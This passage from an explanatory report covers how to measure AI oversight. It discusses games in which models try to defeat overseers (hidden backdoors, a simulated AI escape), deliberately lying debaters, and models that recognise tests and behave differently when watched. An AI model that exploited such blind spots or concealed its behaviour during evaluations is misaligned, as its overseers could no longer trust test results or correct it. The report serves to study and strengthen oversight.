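Measured values of d and f apply to a particular checker and system, either of which may change. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, AI checkers could share more blind spots as people come to depend on them more.

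Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A 400-point gap means the stronger model should win about 10 votes in 11. They used the trends in the games to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap.

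| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side after hearing two AI debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly hostile | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random, even though debate seems far better than the rest.

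These estimates allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller gaps between models make each stage easier, but every stage has to work. Three stages that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 73% of the time.

The individual games are more informative than the final percentages. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In backdoor code, stronger attackers won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those from stronger attackers were no harder to spot. A falling success rate therefore doesn't always mean d has fallen, which is a reason to measure d directly.

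The study used simple games and models that are now old, and the models were told to deceive, so its percentages are poor forecasts for current systems. But it suggests a useful test. A developer can measure d and f with checkers of different strengths, see how quickly the results worsen as the gap in strength between the system and the checker widens, and repeat the test whenever either one changes.

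High accuracy can also be misleading when the system being checked is usually honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical method called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the AI says. If the AI were truthful, the judge would be very accurate without providing any oversight.

They propose measuring whether a method rewards telling the truth. The same question is run twice, once with the AI arguing for the right answer and once with it arguing for the wrong one. The agent score difference compares how far the judge believes it each time:

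agent score difference = log(belief in the true answer) − log(belief in the false answer)

If the judge gives the truthful AI's answer a probability of 80% and the lying AI's answer 60%, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 100%, so the difference is zero and the AI gains nothing by being honest.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small trial with 100 school mathematics problems, using a version of the score with a maximum of 2. Debate scored about 1.4, a judge alone 1.2, and consultancy 0.3 to 0.4. The low score for consultancy fits the human experiments, in which people often followed a single adviser whether it was right or wrong.

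The trial used only one judge model. The lying AI was instructed to lie, so it may not resemble a system with its own reasons to deceive. The score is also an average, so a method could score well by rewarding honesty on most questions while still rewarding a rare, dangerous lie. The researchers therefore suggest looking at the worst scores as well.

### Inserted errors may be easier than real ones

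If inserted errors are unusually obvious, the test will overestimate d. METR raised a similar concern about the exercise in which auditors found a planted objective in a model.

For 42 of the chip designs in Mahmud's study, the models reviewed both a real fault from AI-written code and an artificial one made with a single change, such as swapping one operator for another. They missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Mahmud suggests that the real faults were harder to see because they came in code that an AI had written to look right.

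Software engineers have known about this problem for decades. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) traces the method of inserting errors to Mills in 1972. The method has worked well in practice for estimating how many easy errors remain in a program, but not how many hard ones do.

In the earlier example with an error share of 20%, the challenge helps as long as it catches more than 20% of real errors. A d of 70% is well above that threshold, but if real errors escaped three times as often as inserted ones, as in Mahmud's comparison, d would be only 10% and the challenge would do harm. There is no reason to expect the same ratio elsewhere.

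Using real mistakes from past work makes a test more realistic, but it can include only mistakes that someone found, so the hardest may still be missing. The answer key also needs checking. Mahmud removed six pairs in which the design labeled faulty worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs had accounted for half of the apparent misses.

### A model may recognize a test

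Houston's analysts recognized some tests because the handwriting on the forms was too neat, or fingerprints were in places where nobody would normally hold a crowbar. The laboratory gives a gift card to anyone who correctly identifies a test and charges $1 for a wrong guess. This encourages analysts to report what gave the test away, so the quality division can fix it, but also to look for tests.

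Examiners may answer differently when they recognize a test. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), a 2025 analysis by Scurich and colleagues found that Houston firearms examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they realized that a case was a test. Only three of the 11 examiners had spotted any tests. Other researchers dispute the findings, and the journal has opened an investigation. If the effect is real, both d and f could look lower in tests that examiners recognize than they are in casework.

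An AI critic that recognizes inserted errors as tests could bias the results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model might behave well because it detects that it is being tested, or badly because it infers that its actions have no real consequences. Suppose a critic recognizes 20 of 100 inserted errors and reports all 20. If it catches 70 in total, it has caught 50 of the 80 it didn't recognize, so d for those errors is 62.5%, not 70%. A critic that hid its usual behavior during tests could create a much larger gap.

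The evidence is mixed on how much it matters when a model recognizes that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as usual. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

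Developers can look for signs that a model recognizes when it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety evaluations and during ordinary use, but cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes running tasks from real use in a test environment, which helps researchers tell whether the task or the environment reveals that it is a test.

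Real conversations can also make tests more convincing. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's replies and has a new model write its own. After release, OpenAI can compare the new model's behavior with what the test predicted. However, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that developers still need traditional stress tests for rare failures. An overseer could similarly test a critic by planting errors in copies of real work.

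A random audit of ordinary cases avoids both problems, because it uses real errors and takes place after the checker has finished. Suppose a challenge corrects 140 errors, and an auditor estimates from a random sample that another 140 remain among the unchanged judgments. The detection rate for real errors is then about 50%, even if the challenge caught 70% of the inserted ones. The drawback is the amount of work, especially when errors are rare. If 1% of the remaining judgments are wrong, an auditor would have to check about 3,000 of them to find 30 errors.
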